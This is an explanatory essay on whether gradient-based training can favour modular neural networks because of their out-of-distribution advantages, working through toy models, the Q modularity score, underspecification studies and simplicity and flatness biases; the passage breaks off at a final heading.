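# Can the out-of-distribution benefits of modularity shape what gradient training selects?

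## Training loss, distribution shift and modular networks

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely independently of one another. The human body is modular, for example, because the heart and the liver have separate jobs and a surgeon can replace one without redesigning the other. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, can also be more or less modular. Its developers usually choose a general layout without deciding how modular the network will be, and an automatic procedure then adjusts up to billions of numbers until the network does well on a collection of examples.

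Modular networks often handle situations unlike their training examples better than other networks do. But training responds only to errors on the examples themselves, so it is not obvious that this advantage can influence whether a trained network ends up modular. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to understand, test or repair an AI system one part at a time.

### How training changes a network

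A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training changes only the weights and biases. From here on, "weights" refers to both.

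The training loss is the network's average error on the training data. Where the right answers are numbers, the error on one example is usually the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. For any setting of the weights, the loss has a gradient: a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way against its slope, a rule that Kneusel (2022), in *Math for Deep Learning*, gives in essentially this form:

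new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step lowers that weight by 0.2. Each step changes all the weights at once, and in this plain version of the rule, only the slopes determine the direction of the change.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all the training data, which is too slow for large datasets. Developers therefore estimate it at each step from a new minibatch, a small random sample of examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the example of an image classifier trained on the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet. Ninety passes through the data in minibatches of 256 allow 450,000 steps, and the same number of steps with exact gradients would take 5,000 times as much computation. The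 minibatch estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over possible minibatches equals the exact gradient.

A low training loss does not guarantee good answers on other data, whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, so a fresh sample mainly tests whether the network has memorised its examples or learned the pattern behind them. OOD data come from a source that gives cases or combinations absent from the training data. If all the training inputs lie between −2 and 2, an input of 5 is OOD, and so is a pair of familiar values that never occurred together. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label "OOD" does not by itself specify what has changed between training and use.

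### Four functions, two kinds of solution

A small task helps show what modularity would mean inside a network. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) gave a network four inputs, x₁ to x₄, drawn independently between −2 and 2, to be mapped to four outputs. The first output should be a nonlinear function f₁ of x₁ alone, the second a function f₂ of x₂ alone, and so on. The network had three hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 32 units each, and every unit could connect to every unit in the next layer.

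A modular solution keeps four separate channels. If the units divide evenly, each channel has eight units per hidden layer. Of the 1,024 weights between consecutive hidden layers, 256 connect units in the same channel, and the other 768 are zero.

A mixed solution blends the inputs early and undoes the blending later. For example, one layer might compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ from the first two inputs. Neither is specific to one function, but half of a + b is x₁ and half of a − b is x₂, so a later layer can recover both inputs and the network can still compute f₁ and f₂ exactly. Any blend works as long as later layers can reverse it, which is why, as Qian and colleagues note, there are far more mixed solutions than modular ones.

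The two kinds of solution can give the same outputs and therefore have the same training loss. If the unblending is exact for every possible input, their outputs also match out-of-distribution, and modularity has no advantage there. They can differ out-of-distribution when the unblending works only in the region the training data covered. In a mixed network, the first output is f₁(x₁) plus a leftover term that depends on x₂, x₃ and x₄. Training on enough data pushes this term to zero on the training inputs but does not determine its value elsewhere. A network with four separate channels has no such term, because no path runs from x₂, x₃ or x₄ to the first output.

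### Structure, function and decomposability

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its weights fall into groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if different tasks or subtasks depend on different units, however those units are wired. The four-channel network is modular in both senses, but a network can have one kind of modularity without the other, as discussed below.

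People usually want a third property from modularity, which is decomposability. A network is decomposable if someone can understand, test or change it one part at a time, with predictable effects on the whole. Béna and Goodman list a similar property, separate modifiability, among the marks of a functional module, meaning that damage to one module should not affect how another works. In the four-channel network, an engineer can retrain the third channel without changing the other three outputs. In the mixed network, adjusting one function can disrupt another. Suppose the engineer doubles the weight from x₁ to a, meaning to adjust only the first function. Half of a + b is now 1.5 times x₁, as intended, but half of a − b has become x₂ plus half of x₁, so the second function receives the wrong input. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) give a recent example of decomposability in *Sparsity-driven emergence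 of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They found task-selective parts of small networks by silencing weights one at a time, then recombined such parts to carry out a composite calculation without retraining.

### Measuring modularity with Q

The most common measure of structural modularity is a score called Q, which comes from the study of networks in general: friendships, web pages, metabolic reactions. The idea, as the physicist Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains it, is that few connections between groups are not evidence of much. Putting every node in a single group leaves no connections between groups at all, and says nothing about the network. What counts is having more connections inside the groups than chance would produce. Q is accordingly the fraction of connections that fall inside groups, minus the fraction expected if the same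 nodes kept the same number of connections each but had them placed at random. For any number of groups, *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) has a formula that, with simpler letters, reads

Q = Σ [ s/m − ((2s + t)/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of connections in the network, s is the number inside a group, t is the number from that group to other groups, and Σ sums over all groups. Every connection has two ends, so (2s + t)/2m is the share of all connection ends that lie in the group, and its square is the share of connections expected inside the group by chance.

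Suppose a network has 100 connections and four groups, with 22 connections inside each group and 12 spread evenly between groups. Each group then has s = 22 and t = 6 and contributes 0.22 − 0.0625, so Q = 0.63. If all 100 connections lay inside the groups, Q would be 0.75, the maximum for four equal groups. For g equal groups, the maximum is 1 − 1/g. A score of 0 means no more connections inside groups than chance predicts, and *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* gives typical values of about 0.3 to 0.7 for strongly grouped networks. The score depends on how the network is divided, so researchers normally search for the division with the highest Q and report that score.

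Applying Q to a neural network requires further choices and loses some information. Because weights differ in size, connection strengths have to replace simple counts. The weighted version in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) requires strengths of zero or more, but a network's weights can be negative. Discarding the signs makes two connections that reinforce each other indistinguishable from two that cancel, and the mixed solution relies on cancellation. Q also ignores biases, although a bias can decide whether a unit ever becomes active. A cluster of strong connections around a unit that never activates would still count towards Q.

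*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of Béna and Goodman's study, provides the clearest evidence that wiring can be a misleading guide to specialisation. Béna and Goodman joined two densely wired halves of 100 units each by an adjustable number of cross-connections and gave each half an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so in principle each half needed to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its own digit was odd or even. The maximum Q for two halves is 0.5. At Q = 0.35, usually considered a respectable score, the halves showed little or no specialisation in their own digits. This is because, by their formula, a Q of 0.35 still leaves about 18% of the possible cross-connections in place, or nearly 1,800 in each direction, to carry a one-bit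 message. Two of their three measures of specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections remained. The third, based on which weights the network needs for a given digit, rose earlier but did not increase much until about 0.4.

Functional measures can also mislead. Correlated activity is poor evidence that two parts of a network communicate, because parts that receive the same input will show related activity even if they never exchange a signal. Disabling units is a more direct test. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses it, along with counting shared neurons, to measure functional modularity in models whose design contains no ready-made division by subject. But disabling units only shows which ones a task depends on, not whether the wiring between them and the rest of the network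 is sparse. A claim that a network "is modular" therefore means little unless we know how modularity was measured.

### Why separate parts should help with new cases

The usual argument is that a system with separate parts can recombine what it has already learned. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls this combinatorial generalisation, in which the input is a new combination of familiar components.

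Qian and colleagues tested this with a smooth, bell-shaped function of two inputs, highest where both are zero. The training data covered only cases in which the two inputs had the same sign, and the OOD test used cases in which they had opposite signs. One network had a hand-designed separate channel for each input, and the channels met only in later layers. Its error on the opposite-sign cases was nearly the same as on the same-sign cases. A fully connected network of the same size did much worse on the opposite-sign cases. The network with separate channels generalized better because each channel had received both positive and negative values of its input during training. Only the combinations were new, and the later layers combined the channels' outputs in the same way as before.

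In roughly two or three runs out of twenty, however, the network with separate channels settled on a different function that also fitted the training data but failed badly on the opposite-sign cases. Boopathy and colleagues cite evidence that a modular layout is often not enough in practice, because the modules may not line up with the parts of the task. More importantly, the separate channels in this test were there before training began, so the test shows that modularity can help out-of-distribution but does not explain why training would produce it.

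### Where the question came from

Organisms are modular at many scales, from proteins to organs, but genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by mutating and selecting candidate designs, tend to produce designs that are not modular. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to understand this difference. He drew on work by the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, whose simulated circuits became modular when the goal kept switching between variants built from the same subtasks (called "modularly varying goals"). Wentworth thought that systems under selection come to mirror the modular structure of their environment, and that trained neural networks should probably do so too.

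In 2022 Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who signs as Avery studied the question at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, with Wentworth as their mentor. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) describes the project as research into how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in various learned systems. A selection theorem specifies what internal structure a selection process will favour, and they wanted one that would cover both evolution and gradient training. They measured modularity with Q for lack of anything better, and looked for a replacement based on the information that parts of a network pass to one another. Their attempt to replicate Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment mostly failed, but it led them to suspect that an optimiser with complete information about its task may well produce a finely tuned, non-modular network, and that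 modular designs help when something changes that training did not include.

McDougall and the others cared about modularity because of AI safety. If an agent's goals formed a separate part of its network, people might be able to find, inspect and perhaps alter them. They considered an experiment that would train an agent to navigate a small simulated world, repeatedly changing its objective while the navigation skills it needed stayed the same, in the hope that the objective would end up in its own module. They also sketched a more ambitious plan: developers would locate a system's goals while it was still weak, freeze those weights, and train the rest to much greater ability. They doubted that this would work and offered it mainly to show why the basic research might matter. Even the modest version, though, depends on the goals being in one identifiable place, so gradient training would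 have to favour modular structure for some reason other than its usefulness in situations that training never includes.

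## Why the loss cannot reward performance on data it never sees

Modular networks may do better out-of-distribution, but if gradient training produces them, that cannot be the reason. The argument needs little more than the update rule and the definition of OOD:

1. Each training step depends only on the current weights, the training examples in the minibatch, and settings that the developer fixed in advance, such as the learning rate and the seed for random choices.
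2. The cases that make a source OOD are absent from the training examples.
3. So a network's answers to those cases have no effect on any training step.
4. A benefit can influence which weights training reaches only by affecting some training step.
5. So if a benefit of modularity consists entirely of better answers to OOD cases, it cannot influence whether the trained network is modular.

Network structure can still affect the outcome of training. The gradient for each weight depends on the other weights, so two networks that make the same errors on the training data can have different gradients and develop differently. If modular networks learn the training data faster, or cope better with noise during training, gradient descent may well produce one. The argument allows for such indirect effects and rules out only a direct reward for performance on unseen data.

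### A counterfactual test

Suppose a developer trains a network twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two runs differ only in what happens after training. In one case, two sensors whose readings always matched in the training data begin to give different readings once the network is in use, and a network that processes them separately does much better. In the other case, the readings continue to match, and processing them separately brings no advantage.

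The update rule has no term for performance on data outside the training set. The first step is therefore the same in both runs, so the second step starts from the same weights and is also the same, and so on to the end. Both runs produce the same network, although separation was useful in only one of them.

The test holds the training data fixed, but in practice the world and the data often change together. If an environment is made of separable parts, the training data may reflect them, and a network may become modular in response. But the same data would have made the network just as modular if the environment had changed completely after training ended.

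The test gives a different result when someone acts on OOD performance. A developer who trains ten networks, tries them on unfamiliar cases and keeps the best one is selecting for performance on those cases. Meta-learning does something similar automatically by scoring networks on how well they adapt to new tasks. Premise 1 covers only the steps within one ordinary training run, so it doesn't apply to either process.

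### A model with two weights

A model with two inputs, two weights and no hidden layers shows the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the right answer is always x₁. For example, x₁ could be the reading of a thermometer in the room of interest and x₂ the reading of a second thermometer. The weights (1, 0) are the separated solution, in which x₂ has no path to the output, as in one channel of the four-channel network above.

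Throughout training, both thermometers hang in the same room, so x₂ = x₁. If the readings are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the training loss is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. That includes (1, 0), but also (½, ½), (0, 1) and (3, −2).

The slope of this loss with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Each step moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent goes to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), and approaches (½, ½). It would reach (1, 0) only if w₁ started exactly 1 above w₂.

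Now someone moves the second thermometer to another building, and x₂ varies independently of x₁, still with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error becomes

(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²

which is 0 for the separated solution and ½ for the one that gradient descent found. (A model that always answered 0 would have an error of 1.) Other starting points lead to other results. From (0.3, −0.2), training ends at (0.75, 0.25), with an OOD error of 0.125. From (−0.2, 0.3), it ends at (0.25, 0.75), with an OOD error of 1.125. Both runs finish with zero training loss.

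Something similar happens in a much larger family of cases than the two-weight example. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied tasks in which some of the outputs can be computed in two ways. In one example, an agent has to find one of eight objects. Its input gives three two-valued features of the object (large or small, square or circle, red or blue) and the object's position, as a separate on-off signal for each of the eight. The agent can work out which way to turn from the features, the position, or a mixture of the two.

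Only the solution based on features works on objects that the agent has not encountered. It requires learning only three things, and Jarvis and colleagues calculate that four randomly chosen objects are enough to determine it 91% of the time. A solution based on position can be learned only from all eight. Yet they also proved that for every dataset in the family, gradient descent on a non-modular linear network (one without nonlinear functions) fails to find the solution that uses features alone. The reason is much the same as with the thermometers, since gradient descent spreads weight across all the inputs that predict the answer. Networks with ready-made modules did find the solution, but only when the division between the modules exactly matched the division in the task.

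### A few exceptions in the training data

The result changes if the training data contain even a few cases in which the thermometers disagree. Let a fraction ε of the training examples have an independent x₂. The training loss is now

(1 − ε)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ε[(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²]

and only (1, 0) brings it to zero. Separation now has a benefit that training can respond to, because cases with independent readings are no longer OOD.

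How strongly training responds is another matter. Let s = w₁ + w₂ − 1 be the error in the sum of the weights, and d = w₁ − w₂ − 1 the error in their difference. Rewriting the loss in these terms gives

(1 − ε/2)s² + (ε/2)d²

With learning rate η, each step removes a fraction 2η(2 − ε) of s and a fraction 2ηε of d. The common cases need only the right sum, but the rare ones also need the right difference, which improves more slowly by a factor of (2 − ε)/ε. That factor is 3 if half the examples have independent readings, 19 if 10% do, and 199 if 1% do.

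At 1%, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 39.8% of the error in the sum and 0.2% of the error in the difference. After ten steps, the training loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.005, and most developers would say the model had learned its task. But its weights are about (0.51, 0.49), and its error on independent readings is still 0.48. Removing 99% of the error in the difference takes about 2,300 steps. So separation depends on how common the cases that reward it are in the training data, and on how long training continues after the loss has stopped falling noticeably.

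### The reasoning on the other side

*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to the common view that training favours modularity because modular networks generalize. The post lists several things that make networks more modular, including penalties on large weights, randomly switching off units during training (dropout), and switching between related goals. It also claims that modular networks adapt faster to related goals and even do better on goals they never trained on. In a comment below the post, its author summarizes the reasoning: "Since modularity causes generalization, selecting for generalization selects for modularity."

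The first half of that sentence has some support, including Qian and colleagues' test with separate channels and a theorem in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*. The latter paper scores a network by how consistently its internal activity responds when one component of the input changes, with 1 meaning fully modular. It proves that the extra error on new combinations of familiar components is at most roughly proportional to 1 minus the score.

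The phrase "selecting for generalization" in the second half is the problem. It is reasonable in its original context, training that keeps switching between related goals, because each switch makes the network adapt and slow adaptation raises the loss. In ordinary training on a fixed goal, no step compares networks by how well they generalize out-of-distribution, even if the developer wants them to generalize well. In the thermometer example, the developer can want (1, 0), and (1, 0) would produce good generalization, but gradient descent still goes to (½, ½).

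Developers adopt some techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, because they improve generalization. The penalty pushes the weights towards zero at every step, and would push just as hard if modular networks generalized badly. If the penalty makes networks modular, and modularity makes them generalize, then cause and effect follow the order in the post's title, and generalization does not affect the weights. The developer selected for generalization only by choosing to use the penalty.

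The post also uses "generalization" both for performance on validation data, which are normally in-distribution, and for performance on new goals. Penalties and dropout improve the first, but that is weak evidence about the second. A textbook on biological circuits, quoted in the post, suggests that a fixed goal can even erode modularity. There are typically many connections that break modularity and increase fitness, so even a design that starts out modular soon stops being so. In the thermometer example, a model that starts at (1, 0) stays there, but gradient descent would mix the channels if doing so improved the training loss even slightly.

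### Selection for and selection of

Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. As Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms with it do better on average than those without it, whatever the cause.

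Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a children's toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a container with four platforms, one above another. The holes in the platforms get narrower towards the base, and the balls inside come in different sizes and colours. If all the smallest balls are green, shaking the toy leaves only green balls at the bottom. This is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because the same balls would still fall through if they were painted red.

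The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this distinction caused serious trouble for the theory of natural selection, because something has to make it true that selection was for one of two traits that always occur together. He could see only two candidates, a mind that does the choosing or general laws about which traits are fitter, and he rejected both. Sober replied that selection-for is a claim about causes, and that facts about causes are enough to settle which trait was selected for. Fodor had already conceded this for the toy, where the mechanism determines which property matters.

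Gradient training should be easier to analyse than natural selection because its mechanism is an explicit formula. The comparison is imperfect because gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights rather than culling a population of networks, but we can still ask which properties affect where the weights go. Performance on the training data does, and so can properties that affect how easily the weights get there. Performance on OOD cases does not. Training may reliably produce networks that perform well on those cases, but only because that performance comes along with something else that does affect the weights.

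Ivan Vendrov's 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes a different argument from the one about unseen data, although its title suggests the same one. The post concerns networks that would evaluate several candidate answers internally and return the best. Other writers had proposed that training would favour search because a search procedure is a compact way to specify good behaviour. Vendrov answers that gradient descent has little or no preference for short descriptions and works with a fixed budget of computation and memory. Search would use part of that budget, which could otherwise go to better direct answers.

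This claim is about what helps on the training data, and it would hold even if all later cases resembled that data. Unlike the argument about unseen data, it allows an exception. Vendrov accepts that training might produce search in tasks such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, because search would help during training itself. Applied to modularity, Vendrov's reasoning raises a separate worry. If two channels need the same intermediate result, keeping them apart means computing it twice, which uses more of the units in a network of fixed size.

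### Equal scores, different behaviour

If the training loss does not determine out-of-distribution behaviour, networks that score equally well in-distribution should sometimes behave very differently on other data. Researchers had documented this in practical systems by 2020.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, then a standard language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples from the same source, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on pairs of sentences that share all their words but differ in meaning, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy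 on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The starting weights and the order of the data sometimes decide how a network generalizes, but sometimes the training procedure favors the same generalization in every run, even when it is wrong. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the loss has many minima that attract the network equally, which makes the choice among them "essentially arbitrary". But their runs were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of test. On pairs with passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no run got more than 4% right, although guessing would give 50%.

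The networks that did well on pairs with shared words also seem to differ internally from those that did badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Once a network is in one basin, more training on the same data is unlikely to move it to the other.

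The usual name for this problem in machine learning, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the two thermometers. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so case counts from that period determine the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to such data by gradient descent and got forecasts of the peak that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of one parameter.

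They found the same thing in image classifiers. Fifty copies of the ResNet-50 network, trained with different random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the copies' scores varied only about twice as much as on comparable ordinary images.

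Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters to 460 hours of clear recordings, using six random seeds. On new recordings of the same kind, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the familiar kind of recording did worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them only through the order of the data, dropout and perhaps small numerical differences. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats differences between seeds as a reason to demand stronger evidence before declaring one model better than another.

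None of these studies measured modularity, so they don't show whether the networks that generalized better were also more modular. They do support premise 3 in realistic systems, because the networks differed greatly in OOD performance and training did nothing to remove those differences.

People can sometimes detect these differences, however. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly. They could predict which rule a network would follow out-of-distribution from its attention patterns on in-distribution data alone. These patterns record how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of the others. Surprisingly, disabling a pattern sometimes showed that it had been suppressing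 the rule it predicted. A developer could use this kind of evidence to choose between networks with the same loss, but the loss itself does not include it.

### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that the training loss also excludes held-out in-distribution data, yet networks do well on it. If excluding data from the loss were enough to prevent good performance on it, networks would only memorise their training examples.

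Success on the training data is evidence of success on other data from the same source, which partly explains why trained networks do well on new in-distribution examples. But a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training examples and fail on new ones from the same source, and gradient descent usually avoids them. Gradient descent must therefore have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same training loss. Since this bias helps explain performance even in-distribution, it could also lead to networks that do well out-of-distribution, and it could favour modular ones.

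The argument therefore concerns only *why* training might produce modular networks, and gives no reason to expect that it won't. In the thermometer example, gradient descent from zero finds the pair of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. That sum is ½ for (½, ½) and 1 for (1, 0), so the implicit bias works against separation. The bias may be quite different in a deep network, where a preference for simpler solutions, if there is one, might favour separation.

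Training on familiar cases can also do much to determine how a network handles unfamiliar ones that share parts with them. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tested this with chains of two operations, withholding one pair of operations at a time. Accuracy on the chains that the network had seen was always between 88% and 94%. Accuracy on the withheld pairs averaged 41.8%, while simpler methods that interpolate between known examples reached at most 4.3%. The paper attributes this to each operation also occurring in many other chains, so that whatever the network uses to compute it has to work in those chains too.

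The indirect evidence was stronger for some pairs than for others. In four cases that the paper examines closely, accuracy on the withheld pair ranged from 28.2% to 73.2%. When an operation discards information, a shortcut can fit all the training chains without capturing the operation itself. Success on withheld pairs is the hoped-for benefit of modularity's reusable parts. To the extent that the network has this benefit, training rewarded the parts for their use in chains it had already seen.

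Changing what the loss scores on training examples can matter even more. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) used an artificial world in which action C always has the same result as action A followed by action B, and withheld a tenth of the examples of C. One group of Transformers was trained to predict the next state, and another was trained on an objective aimed at how actions combine. Both reached 100% on the training examples, but on the withheld examples the first group scored 0% and the second 92%. When the training data also left out the paths that lead to the same results through A and then B, the second group's score fell to 50%. The second group's advantage came from a different objective on the training data, and no step used the networks' answers to the withheld examples.

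### Training that never repeats an example

Modern language models often train on so much text that they process most of it only once. When every minibatch is a fresh sample, each update depends on the network's errors on examples it has not yet trained on. On average, the gradient then equals the gradient of the expected loss over the whole distribution the text comes from. Training therefore optimizes in-distribution generalization directly, rather than as a by-product of fitting a particular set of examples.

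Training on fresh samples does not help out-of-distribution performance, because those samples still come from the training source. In the thermometer example, a developer could train on a million fresh readings from the same room without changing the difference between the weights.

Ginjala and colleagues' main results come from a single pass through their 460 hours of speech, and the spread of 8.57 points on Common Voice still appeared. More data of the same kind didn't help. Seeds differed more in how unequally the model treated groups of speakers with 460 hours of clear recordings than with 100. Those differences shrank but did not disappear when the researchers went up to 960 hours and included more varied recordings. They could not establish how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from quantity. But the improvement is what one would expect if variety works like the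 rare independent readings in the thermometer example, by moving some cases that used to be OOD into the training data.

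## Whether simpler or flatter solutions are more modular

Training could still produce modular networks, without any reward for OOD performance, if it tends towards some other property that modular networks have. The two main candidates are simplicity and flatness. A simple solution computes a function with a short description. A flat solution has nearly the same training loss after small changes to its weights. For either property to lead to modularity, training has to find solutions with that property, and those solutions have to be modular. The first condition has good support, at least for simplicity, but support for the second is much weaker.

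### Random weights and simple functions

The case for simplicity starts with untrained networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Some functions have far more weight settings than others, and weights picked at random most often produce simple functions.

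In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) worked this out for networks with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. To measure a function's complexity, K, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and estimated how short a compression method could make it. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so nearly all functions are complex. But with ordinary random weights, the probability of any particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so random weights give simple and complex functions about equally often.

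The bias matters once training begins. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all 64 training examples, and one picked at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs. The trained networks did far better when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, the networks generalized much worse. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. Weakening the bias also hurt performance on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

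To a first approximation, gradient training found the same functions one would get by choosing weights at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training data. So the preference for simple functions need not come from gradient descent. This partly answers Vendrov's point that gradient descent itself has little preference for short descriptions, since most of the weight settings it could end at may compute simple functions anyway.

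The bias depends on the network's design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace it largely to the ReLU activation function. They used an automatic search to find other activation functions for particular tasks, and networks with these learned more complex functions. These networks did better on several kinds of problem, including many with tabular data, but barely better at classifying images. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper that discusses Mingard and colleagues' work, likewise treats a preference for simplicity as an assumption about the data, and one that has no universal justification.

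### Compositional mappings have short descriptions

*Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the best argument that simple solutions have separate parts. A mapping is compositional if each part of the output depends on its own part of the input. Ren and Sutherland show that, among mappings that give every input a different output, the compositional ones have the shortest descriptions.

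*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) includes a small example with four objects and four possible outputs, which allow 256 mappings. Suppose the objects are red or blue and square or round, and the outputs are two-digit binary codes. In a compositional mapping, one digit gives the colour and the other gives the shape. Eight mappings are compositional, because either digit can give the colour and either value of each feature can be coded as 1. Another 16 give each object its own code, but one digit depends on both colour and shape. For example, the first digit might give the colour, while the second is 1 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the other two objects.

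Specifying one of the eight compositional mappings takes 3 bits, and specifying one of all 24 unambiguous mappings takes about 4.6. The gap grows quickly with the number of objects. With two features of ten values each, which gives 100 objects, a compositional mapping takes about 45 bits and an arbitrary unambiguous one takes about 525.

The condition that every object gets a different output matters because a mapping that gives all four objects the same code is even simpler, and training avoids it only because its loss is high. So simplicity leads to compositional mappings only on tasks where the loss rules out even simpler mappings.

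A larger problem is that these results concern functions, while modularity concerns how a network computes them. In the four-function example, a mixed network that exactly unblends its inputs computes the same function as the network with four separate channels, so a bias towards simple functions can't favour one over the other.

A preference for simplicity could matter when the mixed network's unblending is exact only on the training data. On other data, its outputs then contain leftover terms, which probably make the whole function more complex. The preference might therefore favour the network that does better out-of-distribution. But it would do so by removing the leftover terms, which a mixed network can also do by unblending its inputs exactly everywhere.

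### Flatness as volume

Flatness is a property of the weights, so it could in principle distinguish two networks that compute the same function. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the flatness of a solution by the volume of nearby weight settings with a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A lower λ means that more of these settings remain when ε is small.

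In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights raises the loss. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a loss that, near a solution, is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, so λ is 5. If the loss depends on only eight of the weights, the other two can vary freely and λ is 4. Ignoring constant factors, lowering λ by 1 makes the volume a million times larger when ε is one millionth.

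The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. With enough data, Bayesian learning favours a combination of low loss and low λ. Murfet says in the interview that extending this result to gradient descent has no rigorous justification. The extension is a prediction to test, and his group has found stages in the training of language models with about three million weights that resemble those the theory predicts.

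Even if gradient descent favours flat solutions, flatness may not distinguish separated solutions from mixed ones. In the thermometer example, the training loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², a single square in two weights. The learning coefficient is therefore ½ at every solution, and the separated solution (1, 0) is exactly as flat as the mixed solution (½, ½). Moving along the flat direction changes the OOD error but not the training loss, so flatness here is partly a sign of underspecification.

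### The argument from free directions

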